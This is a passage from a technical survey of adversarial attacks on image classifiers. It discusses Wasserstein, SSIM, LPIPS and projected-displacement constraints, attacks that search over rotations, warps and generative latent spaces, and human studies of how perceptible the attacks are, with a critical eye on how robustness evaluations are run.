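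*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this description to certify robustness. Many earlier certificates start from the range of values each pixel can take. Those ranges are almost uninformative here, as Wong and colleagues had noted, because a small budget can empty or fill a single pixel. Levine and Feizi instead add random noise to the flows and take the network's most common answer. Their best median certified radius was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.00022 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, attacks needed a radius about a hundred times larger, but Levine and Feizi tested with projected Sinkhorn, so the real gap is probably smaller.

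In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on the flows. In initial experiments, this attack was about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack, but its changes were about 1.2 times larger. They did not compare it with the exact method.

Later work continued to use inexact projections. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) still used the 2019 attack, at a radius of 0.1. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of heart signals. The distance between two such signals has a formula, the sum of the absolute differences between their running totals, but the projection does not. They therefore reduced the distance by gradient descent until the signal was inside the ball, which may not give the nearest point.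 They also capped the change at each time step, and loosening that cap sometimes made the attack succeed less often, which is again a sign that the search was failing.

Much recent work with "Wasserstein" in its title puts the ball around a whole distribution of data, not around a single image whose brightness can move between pixels. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this with the test data, so an attacker can change some images a lot and others not at all. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), one CIFAR-100 network kept about 39% accuracy when the change to every image was limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞, but about 2% when that limit applied only to the average change.

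There has been little evidence for the original hope that robustness in this ball would carry over to everyday distortions. Hu and colleagues trained networks against their stronger attack and then shifted, rotated and blurred the test images. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% under a light blur and from 64.1% to 70.6% under a 20-degree rotation, but lowered it from 93.6% to 81.7% under a shift of 20% of the image width. Hu and colleagues suggest that the radius the networks withstand is too small for the larger distortions. Another obstacle is that the 5-by-5 plans cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels at any budget.

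## Perceptual distances and attempts to project onto them

A Wasserstein ball contains small movements of brightness but excludes a slight brightening of the whole image. A perceptual distance should be small whenever two images look alike, however they differ. Two such measures, SSIM (2004) and LPIPS (2018), have been used as constraints in attacks. SSIM is a short formula, while LPIPS requires a trained neural network.

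### SSIM and a convex variant

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares two patches of an image by their average brightness and by the pattern of light and dark around that average. With the usual constants, it is the product of two factors:

S₁ = (2ab + C₁) / (a² + b² + C₁)

S₂ = (2c + C₂) / (v + w + C₂)

Here a and b are the mean pixel values of the two patches, v and w are their variances, and c is their covariance. For pixel values between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. Identical patches score 1. The SSIM of two whole images is usually the average score over many local patches.

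Brightening a two-pixel patch from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.7) preserves its pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.98. Flattening the same patch to (0.5, 0.5) erases the pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.08, although both changes have the same size in every ℓp norm. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows the same effect on a handwritten 3. Two attacks altered the digit by almost equal amounts in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance, but one result had an SSIM of 0.58 and was easy to read, while the other had an SSIM of 0.39 and was nearly destroyed. However, SSIM, like the norms, handles rotations and shifts poorly.

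An attack constrained by SSIM may use only images whose score is above some threshold. Hameed and György call this problem hard because SSIM is not concave, but its two factors, S₁ and S₂, are easier to handle separately. Requiring S₁ to be at least 1 − ε₁² restricts the mean brightness to an interval. Requiring S₂ to be at least 1 − ε₂² restricts the pattern (the image minus its mean) to a Euclidean ball centred on the original pattern divided by 1 − ε₂². Both sets are convex, so their intersection is too.

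In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) used this observation to build an attack. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which made the problem convex, so a perceptual constraint need not produce a difficult set. In a test on one digit, the brightness limit mattered far less than the pattern limit, so they fixed the mean brightness and derived a formula that quickly gives an approximate solution.

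Even with this result, the true loss is not concave, so the attack has to repeat the calculation with fresh gradients. As printed, the algorithm replaces the original image with the latest candidate after every failed round. Each round then limits only the change since the previous one, so the final image can drift out of the set around the original. An evaluator would have to measure the final image against the original. The variant also treats the whole image as one patch, so its set differs from one that limits the usual average over local patches.

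### LPIPS and the shape of its balls

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what happens inside a network when it processes two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built the first attacks that use it as a constraint. They run an image through a trained classifier and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer has many channels, so every position in it has a list of values, one per channel. They scale each list to length 1, divide the layer by the square root of its number of positions, and join all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

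d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

This version omits the channel weights that the original LPIPS fits to human judgements. The network is usually AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with outputs taken from five layers. Since those outputs are never negative, two scaled lists can differ by at most √2, so the whole distance is at most √10, or about 3.2.

The constraint d(x, x′) ≤ ε defines an ordinary ball in the space of φ, but the attack searches over images, and the set of images that satisfy the constraint can be non-convex. For example, a simplified network with one layer and no scaling might have two ReLU units, whose inputs u and v are weighted sums of the pixels and whose outputs are max(u, 0) and max(v, 0). If the original image has u = 0.3 and v = 0.4, and ε is 0.5, then an image with u = −1 and v = 0.8 has outputs (0, 0.8) and lies at distance 0.5, so it is allowed. An image with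 u = 0.3 and v = 0.9 also lies at distance 0.5. The average of these two images has u = −0.35 and v = 0.85, which gives outputs (0, 0.85) and a distance of 0.54, so it is not allowed.

A ReLU unit gives the same output for every negative input, so the ball stretches a long way in one direction without getting any wider there. A real LPIPS network has thousands of these units in successive layers, and its ball could consist of separate pieces.

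### Perceptual PGD

The first attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, perceptual PGD, takes a step and then projects, as ordinary PGD does, but it has to approximate both the step and the projection.

For the step, the attack needs the change δ that raises the loss most while moving the image by at most η in LPIPS distance. Near the current image, φ is roughly linear, so φ(x + δ) is close to φ(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. The problem becomes

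maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. This is the steepest step for an ellipsoid, as in the work of Kouni and colleagues, except that the matrix JᵀJ changes with every move. If LPIPS is three times as sensitive to one pixel as to another, and the loss gradient is the same for both, the step changes the sensitive pixel by one ninth as much (assuming that the two don't interact).

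For a photograph, JᵀJ is as large as a full transport plan, so the attack never constructs it. Instead, it solves JᵀJδ = g for δ by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of JᵀJ with vectors. To multiply J by a vector v, the attack runs the network on the current image and on a copy shifted by 0.001v, then divides the difference in φ by 0.001. It then multiplies the result by Jᵀ with one backward pass through the network. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five rounds of conjugate gradient. An exact solution could take as many rounds as there are pixel values, so δ only approximates the best direction.

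If the step ends outside the ball, the attack projects with a version of Newton's method. It repeats the linearised projection step, aiming for a distance of ε − 0.01, until the image is inside:

x′ ← x′ − (d(x′, x) − ε + 0.01) · ∇d / ‖∇d‖².

Two or three updates are usually enough. The result is feasible once the loop finishes, but it may not be the nearest feasible point. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried bisection along the line back to the original image, with ten halvings. By their count, 40 steps of perceptual PGD with bisection take 800 forward and 800 backward passes through a network, compared with 40 of each for ordinary PGD.

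### The Lagrangian attack

Their second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, is a penalty method that runs almost entirely without projection. It maximises the margin loss minus λ times any excess of the LPIPS distance over ε. Suppose the margin loss rises by 3 for each unit of LPIPS distance at the boundary. With λ = 1, the objective still rises by 2 per unit outside the ball, so the search leaves it. With λ = 10, the objective falls by 7 per unit, so the search turns back.

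The right λ differs from image to image, so the attack starts at 0.01 and runs a full search. If the result is outside the ball, it multiplies λ by ten and searches again, for up to five searches. Each step follows the gradient of the penalised objective, and the attack uses a trial move in that direction to estimate how far to go for a given change in LPIPS. The steps start at a length of ε and shrink to a tenth of that. The attack projects once at the end if the last search is still outside the ball.

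A fast variant raises λ from 1 to 10 within a single search and skips the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it for adversarial training and say it can't be used for evaluation because its images may lie outside the ball.

They also swapped the two projection methods in attacks on one network they had trained against perceptual attacks. The table shows its robust accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The budget was 0.5 for distances computed with AlexNet and 0.25 for distances computed with the attacked network, because AlexNet's distances are about twice as large.

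| Attack | Network that measures LPIPS | Bisection | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| Perceptual PGD | The attacked network | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Lagrangian | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Lagrangian | The attacked network | 39.6% | 53.8% |

Within each row, only the projection differs, and it changes the score by up to 16.5 percentage points. Neither projection method is reliably better. In the AlexNet rows, the Lagrangian attack shows that true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%, so perceptual PGD overstated it by at least 26 points even with the better projection.

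### Whether LPIPS tracks what people see

To test whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original image and an altered one, in random order, and asked whether the two were the same or different. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them. The altered images came from seven attacks at three budgets each, and the study gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

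The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network tracked people's answers better than ℓ2 distance did. But this correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly, and a search for the worst image in a ball depends on individual images.

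In the same study, people could see some of the changes made within an LPIPS budget of 0.5, especially those found by a stronger attack. They noticed 9% of the changes made by perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by the Lagrangian attack. At a budget of 1, they noticed 25% and 45%. The stronger attack may find visible changes that LPIPS underrates, though perceptual PGD may also have used less of its budget. For comparison, people noticed 11% of ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 39% of those of 8/255.

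### The test on ImageNet-100

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran both attacks, the fast variant, and their own general-purpose solver on the whole ImageNet-100 validation set of 5,000 images. They used a budget of 0.5 and targeted a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had published. In the table, an attack succeeds only if its image fools the network and lies inside the ball.

| Method | Margin loss: success | Margin loss: outside the ball | Cross-entropy: success | Cross-entropy: outside the ball |
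|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.44% |
| Lagrangian attack | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Fast Lagrangian variant | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.54% | 73.8% |
| General solver | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.62% |

Liang and colleagues had reason to expect a success rate near 100%. For each of 85 of the images, they had first used their solver to look for the smallest LPIPS change that fools this network. Every radius they found was far below 0.5, so a good attack at 0.5 should have succeeded on all 85. The full run then extended this to the other images.

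Liang and colleagues, who ran the test, also built the winning solver. Anyone can check its 100% result by confirming that each returned image is feasible and fools the network. The rivals' results need more scrutiny, because poor settings can make an attack look weak. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that the same network kept 31.1% accuracy under perceptual PGD and 1.6% under the Lagrangian attack, which means error rates of 68.9% and 98.4%. Liang and colleagues found a similar error rate for the Lagrangian attack, 97.0%, but only 38.5% for perceptual PGD, so the set-up of perceptual PGD must have differed between the two tests. Even in its designers' own test, perceptual PGD missed almost a third of the images.

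The network mislabels about a quarter of these images even without an attack. If the success rates include those images, as the solver's 100% rate suggests, perceptual PGD with cross-entropy caused almost no additional errors. It also returned some images outside the ball, which a working projection would have prevented.

Switching from the margin loss to cross-entropy also lowered the Lagrangian attack's success rate by 16.5 percentage points, with the same set and search method. Liang and colleagues attribute their own solver's trouble with cross-entropy to the loss's gradient, which can become so large that it outweighs the pressure to stay inside the ball. The same imbalance would also explain why the fast variant left the ball in 73.8% of cases with cross-entropy and 41.6% with the margin loss. An evaluator who used the margin loss and did not check whether the results stayed inside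 the ball could have credited the fast variant with up to 98.4% success. That is close to the true figure, but the variant had found valid adversarial examples in only 56.8% of cases.

### Whether the budget is too large

Liang and colleagues conclude from the small radii that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. The radii alone do not support this, because they measure how fragile one network is, whereas a budget should depend on whether people notice the change or would label the image differently. If nobody could see a change of 0.5, a robust accuracy of zero would be an accurate and alarming result.

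The human study gives better grounds for a smaller budget, because people noticed more than a quarter of the Lagrangian attack's changes at 0.5. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, that attack also left every ImageNet-100 network with at most 2.4% accuracy and every CIFAR-10 network with at most 9.8%. Scores so close to zero make it hard to tell which network is more robust. Reporting the radius of each image would avoid this problem, though the usefulness of the radii would still depend on how far one trusts the distance.

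### Attacks on the distance itself

Because a neural network computes LPIPS, adversarial changes can distort the distance too. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that moved the network's internal activations as far as possible. These changes raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 on nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. An LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 therefore excludes some changes whose ℓ∞ size is at most 0.05.

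How serious this is depends on whether people can see the changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues call them nearly imperceptible, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 is almost 13/255, and participants in the earlier study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Their formula for LPIPS also includes the learned weights and omits the square root, so the threshold of 0.5 does not carry over directly. The attack shows that an attacker can inflate LPIPS, but it does not test the opposite error, a visible change with a small LPIPS distance, which is the one that would let mislabelled images into the ball.

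Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested LPIPS on a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted images looked more like a reference. For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS matched people's judgments 83.5% of the time. An attack that changed one of the two images by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm lowered this to 68.4%. Their remedy, R-LPIPS, learns the channel weights by adversarial training and leaves AlexNet unchanged. It scored 83.0% without an attack and 74.8% with one, a drop of about eight points, compared with about fifteen for LPIPS.

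They then used R-LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks, again with a budget of 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against perceptual attacks, accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under perceptual PGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under the Lagrangian attack. They present these as stronger attacks, but R-LPIPS gives much lower values than LPIPS to the same images, so a budget of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. Without a human study that matches the two budgets, the larger set of allowed images could account for the entire drop in accuracy.

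### Projected displacement

More recent distances fit human judgements more closely but do not make projection easier. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues write in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) that DreamSim, whose developers tuned large vision networks on human judgements of similarity, also has non-convex balls with no exact projection. They propose a different kind of measure, projected displacement, which depends on the classification task rather than human vision.

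Limiting projected displacement limits how far an image can move towards images of other classes. For an original image x and a training image z with a different label, let u be the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1. A change δ moves x by δ·u in that direction. Projected displacement is the largest value, over all the chosen images z, of this movement divided by half the distance from x to z, with movement away from z counted as zero. A value of 1 means the change has gone halfway towards an image of another class, measured along the line to it. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues choose 50 representative images from each class.

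These sets really are convex. A limit of ε requires

δ·u ≤ ½ε‖z − x‖₂

for every z. Each such condition is linear in δ and keeps everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the allowed changes form an intersection of half-spaces. Exact projection takes an iterative procedure, because there are almost 50,000 conditions. A quick substitute is to shrink the change until it satisfies all of them. Suppose that images have two pixels, with one image of another class at distance 1 along the first pixel and another at distance 2 along the second. With ε = 1, the conditions are δ₁ ≤ 0.5 and δ₂ ≤ 1. For δ = (1, 0.8), exact projection gives (0.5, 0.8), while shrinking gives (0.5, 0.4) and discards half of a harmless change.

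Making the set convex also leaves it unbounded. In the example, δ = (−5, −5) has a projected displacement of zero. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, about three times the number of conditions, so at least 100,000 independent directions are at right angles to every u. The measure is zero for any change in those directions, so only the valid pixel range limits how large the change can be. Some of those changes could turn the picture into something that the representative images don't cover.

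Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an exact version excludes every change of label when ε is below 1, but computing it requires knowing the correct label of every possible image. Tramèr and colleagues found the same obstacle for any perfect distance. The practical version uses a sample and has no such guarantee. It can also exclude changes that preserve the label. On a photograph of a rose hip, a strong motion blur scored 1.30, although the fruit was still recognisable, while Gaussian noise of the same ℓ∞ size scored 0.82.

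On average, the measure separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For both projected displacement and DreamSim, some threshold admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the typical difference between two images of different classes. No threshold did this for ℓ∞ distance. As in the LPIPS study, these results are averages over changes that nobody had optimised against the measure.

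Muthukumar and colleagues' robustness scores need more caution. They tested six published ImageNet defences, limiting changes to the image both to an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 and by projected displacement. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone to 32% under both, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. True robust accuracy cannot fall when the set of allowed changes shrinks, so a rise is expected. But AutoAttack searched the ℓ∞ ball without regard to the second limit, which was enforced by projection only at the end. Enforcing a limit only at the end greatly weakened the ℓ1 attacks that Shirian and colleagues tested, so accuracy may have risen partly because the attack was weaker. Since the set is convex and has an exact projection, an attack could enforce both limits at every step, and Muthukumar and colleagues invite others to develop such attacks.

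## Searching over transformations and generated images

Reparametrisation, which searches over the settings of a transformation instead of over pixels, can avoid a difficult projection. For example, the copies of a photograph rotated by up to 30° in either direction form a curve in pixel space. The curve is not convex, because the average of two rotated copies is a double exposure rather than another rotated copy, and projecting an arbitrary image onto it would mean finding the nearest rotated copy. But if T(x, θ) is the photograph x rotated by the angle θ, the search can run over θ, and the constraint becomes the interval from −30° to 30°. When a step takes θ to 34°, the projection clips it to 30°.

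With several parameters, each with its own limits, the interval becomes a box, and clipping each parameter separately gives the exact projection. PGD also needs the slope of the loss with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this is the sum, over all pixels, of the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel times the rate at which the pixel changes with θ.

This works only if the image changes gradually with θ. Rotating or shifting an image moves most pixels to positions between the points of the pixel grid, so programs interpolate, setting each new pixel to a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. Interpolation provides the gradient, but the loss can now have peaks that it did not have in pixel space. Suppose an image is a single row of pixels, the attack may shift it by up to three pixels either way, and the loss is simply the brightness at one position:

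| Shift in pixels | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The loss changes linearly between whole-pixel shifts. PGD with small steps gets stuck at a shift of 0, where the loss is 0.4, although a shift of 2 gives 0.9. From a uniformly random start, it reaches the highest loss only a third of the time. The transformation creates the lower local maxima where PGD gets stuck. The interval of shifts is convex and the projection is exact, and because the loss is linear in the pixels, a search over any convex set of images would have no such maxima.

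### Rotations and shifts

The best-known test of this problem comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their transformation has three parameters, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the image width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared three ways of searching this box:

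- PGD from a random start, with 200 steps of 1% of the parameter range.
- Ten random transformations, of which the attack keeps the one that the network handles worst.
- A grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 transformations in all.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, along with their average accuracy after one random transformation.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
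|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

An evaluator using only PGD would have reported 62.7% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose true robust accuracy is at most 2.8%. PGD starts from a random transformation, which alone lowers accuracy to 60.9%, so the 200 gradient steps did not strengthen the attack. PGD was also largely ineffective on ImageNet, where a network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images had 65.96% accuracy without an attack and 66.05% under PGD.

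Gradients did help against some networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes, PGD reduced accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 58.3% for one random transformation, perhaps because adversarial training had made the loss smoother. Ten random tries reduced accuracy further, to 19.4%, and the grid search reduced it to 6.0%.

When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images, they found many low peaks. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is little help in choosing which way to search. The angles that fool a network also form separate intervals, so a network may fail at one angle, recover at a slightly larger one and then fail again.

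Random tries work well because many images have plenty of transformations that fool the network. If a share p of an image's transformations fool the network, ten random tries find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 89% when p is 20% but only 10% when p is 1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that a fifth or more of the grid fooled the network for a significant fraction of images, while most images had only a few fooling transformations. The grid does better than ten random tries because it finds fooling transformations that random tries often miss on images with only a few.

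This comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, which had a single start. Ten PGD runs that also kept their starting points as candidates would do at least as well as ten random tries. But they would take 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes through the network for each image, while the grid takes 775 forward passes, so there is little reason to use gradients for three parameters.

Lost picture content is not the main cause of the failures. Rotation pushes the corners out of the frame and leaves black areas, so the researchers also trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

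Robustness in an ℓ∞ ball did not carry over to rotations and shifts. On MNIST, accuracy under grid search was 26.0% for the ordinary network and 1.2% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes. Training on random rotations and shifts raised grid-search accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.9%, and training on the worst of ten such transformations per image raised it to 69.2%. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same limits and penalized differences between a network's outputs on the original and transformed images. The penalty removed about a fifth of the remaining errors under attack on CIFAR-10.

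Yang and colleagues also consider an ideal case in which all the slightly rotated versions of a scene form one set with one label, and different scenes have separate sets. They prove that, in this case, a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. The proof does not cover norm balls, because balls around different images can overlap. In practice, nobody knows where in its set a photograph lies, so attacks search a range around the photograph, which can include images outside the ideal set. For example, if the camera was already tilted by 20°, a budget of 30° allows an image tilted by 50°.

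### Why grids stop working

A grid with n values for each of d parameters has nᵈ points. Halving the spacing in the three-parameter box raises the number of points from 775 to 4,941 (9 × 9 × 61), which is still feasible. A grid over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image would contain about 10⁹²⁵ images, even with only two settings per value.

A grid search can miss more of the loss when its points are farther apart. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the box, and no point of the box is more than r from a grid point, the highest loss on the grid is within L·r of the true maximum. L is usually unknown for a neural network, so the grid results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The bound is probably looser for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, because the grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and a 2° rotation step moves the corner of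 the image by 7 pixels on ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

A search can also use earlier results to choose which points to try next. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tests a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A network locates the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver computes the position from them. The attack rotates the picture, as if the aircraft were banking, and succeeds if the estimated position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres. On 100 images, Auto-PGD did no better than random search, and it did worse than random search when the attack could also change the contrast.

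GeoRobust searches the box of possible transformation parameters with DIRECT, an algorithm from 1993. DIRECT evaluates the centre of the box, divides the box into smaller ones and evaluates their centres. It then keeps dividing every box that could contain the maximum under some assumed rate of change, which favours both boxes with high values and large boxes it has barely explored. With rotations of up to 10° and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, GeoRobust pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds, while Auto-PGD levelled off at about 500.

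For most distances from the runway, Auto-PGD could not make 90% of the images fail at any angle up to 45°, the largest tested. GeoRobust did so at about 15° close to the runway and about 30° further away. Sudden jumps in the error probably contribute to Auto-PGD's difficulties. Theau and Ducoffe set the error to 5,000 metres when the network doesn't find the runway, and a gradient measured just before such a jump does not reflect it.

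When an attack reaches 45° without succeeding, Theau and Ducoffe call the result a zone of guaranteed robustness, but a failed search does not guarantee robustness. They report that GeoRobust eliminates over 80% of the search space within ten iterations. DIRECT works without a known limit on how fast the error changes, so a finite number of samples cannot prove that the regions it has set aside are safe.

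### Warps, weather and frequency coefficients

Having few parameters makes grid search practical, but it may also be part of why gradient-based search fails. At a local maximum, no small step in any direction increases the loss. This can easily happen by chance with three parameters, but with 100,000 there may usually be some direction that increases it. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that the low dimension mattered but did not test this separately.

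Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built gradient attacks on transformations with many more parameters:

| Attack | What the search changes |
|---|---|
| Elastic | A displacement for every pixel |
| JPEG | Frequency coefficients of small image patches |
| Fog | Parameters of an algorithm that draws cloudy patterns |
| Snow | The intensity and direction of snowflakes |
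| Gabor | The orientation, bandwidth and other properties of striped noise |

The elastic attack optimizes a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel, or 100,352 parameters for a 224-by-224 image. After each gradient step, it clips every displacement to the range from −ε to ε. It then smooths the displacements with a 25-by-25 filter, so that neighbouring pixels move together, and uses interpolation to build the warped image. Because smoothing averages the displacements, they stay within this range.

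The JPEG attack is closer to ordinary PGD. JPEG compression describes each small patch as a sum of wave patterns, and the attack limits how much each pattern's coefficient may change. Converting pixels to coefficients is linear, so before rounding, the allowed set is a convex, tilted box in pixel space. JPEG then rounds the coefficients, and because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, Kang and colleagues replaced it with a differentiable approximation.

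For fog, snow and Gabor noise, ε controls the strength of the distortion, not the range of the parameters. For all three, random patterns had little effect on the classifier, but optimised ones made it misclassify images with high confidence. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so the attack did not succeed by hiding more of the picture. The elastic attack was harder to optimise and needed 30 steps during training instead of 10. All the attacks used 200 steps for evaluation.

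This shows that gradients can do much better than random choice in these larger boxes, but not that they come close to the worst case, because no grid can check them. The largest distortions are also doubtful as tests, because Kang and colleagues raised ε until either an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people. Their attacks became the basis of a score for robustness to unforeseen changes. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used a later version of the score, which has 20 attacks.

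Parametrised changes are also easy to combine. An attack can rotate and shift an image and then add a small ℓ∞ change δ, giving T(x, θ) + δ. The projection clips θ to its box and δ to its ball separately. A thorough search would run PGD on δ once for every θ in the grid, or 775 times per image. On CIFAR-10, shifts alone lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, rotations alone by 68, and the two together by 90. Engstrom and colleagues found that adding ℓ∞ changes lowered accuracy further, with the total loss again roughly equal to the sum of the separate losses. A network can therefore remain acceptably accurate under each kind of change alone and still fail when they are combined.

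### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative model can supply T for changes that have no formula like the one for rotation. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator g, which turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. An attack can keep the model fixed and search over images g(z + δ), where the length of δ is at most ε. If a step makes δ longer than ε, projection rescales it to length ε. The attack can compute gradients through the generator because it is a neural network.

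Attacking a particular photograph x first requires finding a code z for which g(z) resembles x. This step, called inversion, is rarely exact. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists inversion as a weakness of an earlier GAN-based attack, along with the small range of images a GAN can produce and the need for a separate generator for each kind of image, such as faces. Inversion errors can also distort a robustness score. If the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels g(z), it has failed before the attack changes anything, so an evaluator should count these cases separately.

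Some attacks generate an image from a class label instead of editing a photograph. These attacks have no x or S(x), so they yield an error rate on generated images, not robust accuracy in the usual sense. Similarity measures also lose their meaning. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that for one such attack, measures like SSIM and LPIPS compare two different images of the same class.

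The radius of a latent ball is a poor measure of how much the image can change. If one latent direction affects the pixels ten times as strongly as another, a small ball maps to roughly an ellipsoid in pixel space, ten times longer in the first direction than in the second. These sensitivities also vary between latent codes, so the same radius ε can allow a faint change to one image and a drastic change to another.

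A small latent radius doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same either. Suppose a continuous generator can produce both cats and dogs. The correct label has to change somewhere on the straight line from a cat's code to a dog's code, and even a tiny latent ball around that point contains images with different labels. A generator that takes the class as a separate input reduces this problem, but it isn't guaranteed to produce a recognisable member of that class for every code.

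### Whether people can tell

Papers that propose attacks without a norm limit usually claim that the resulting images look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *SCOOTER* with 346 participants. They ran three attacks that change an image's colours and three that use diffusion models against an ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

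The study used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are alike. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the data showed that its mean rating was within 0.2 points of the mean for real images, and none of the six attacks met this standard.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
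| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Changes a diffusion model's latent code | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Samples images near the original in meaning | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's latent space | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

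The smallest gap, for AdvPP, is 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted difference. Natural Color Fool had by far the highest success rate and the lowest rating, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the highest rating. Ranking these attacks by success alone would put the most visible one first. The diffusion-based attacks were not consistently rated higher than the colour-based ones, since the simple hue shift received a higher rating than two of the three diffusion-based attacks.

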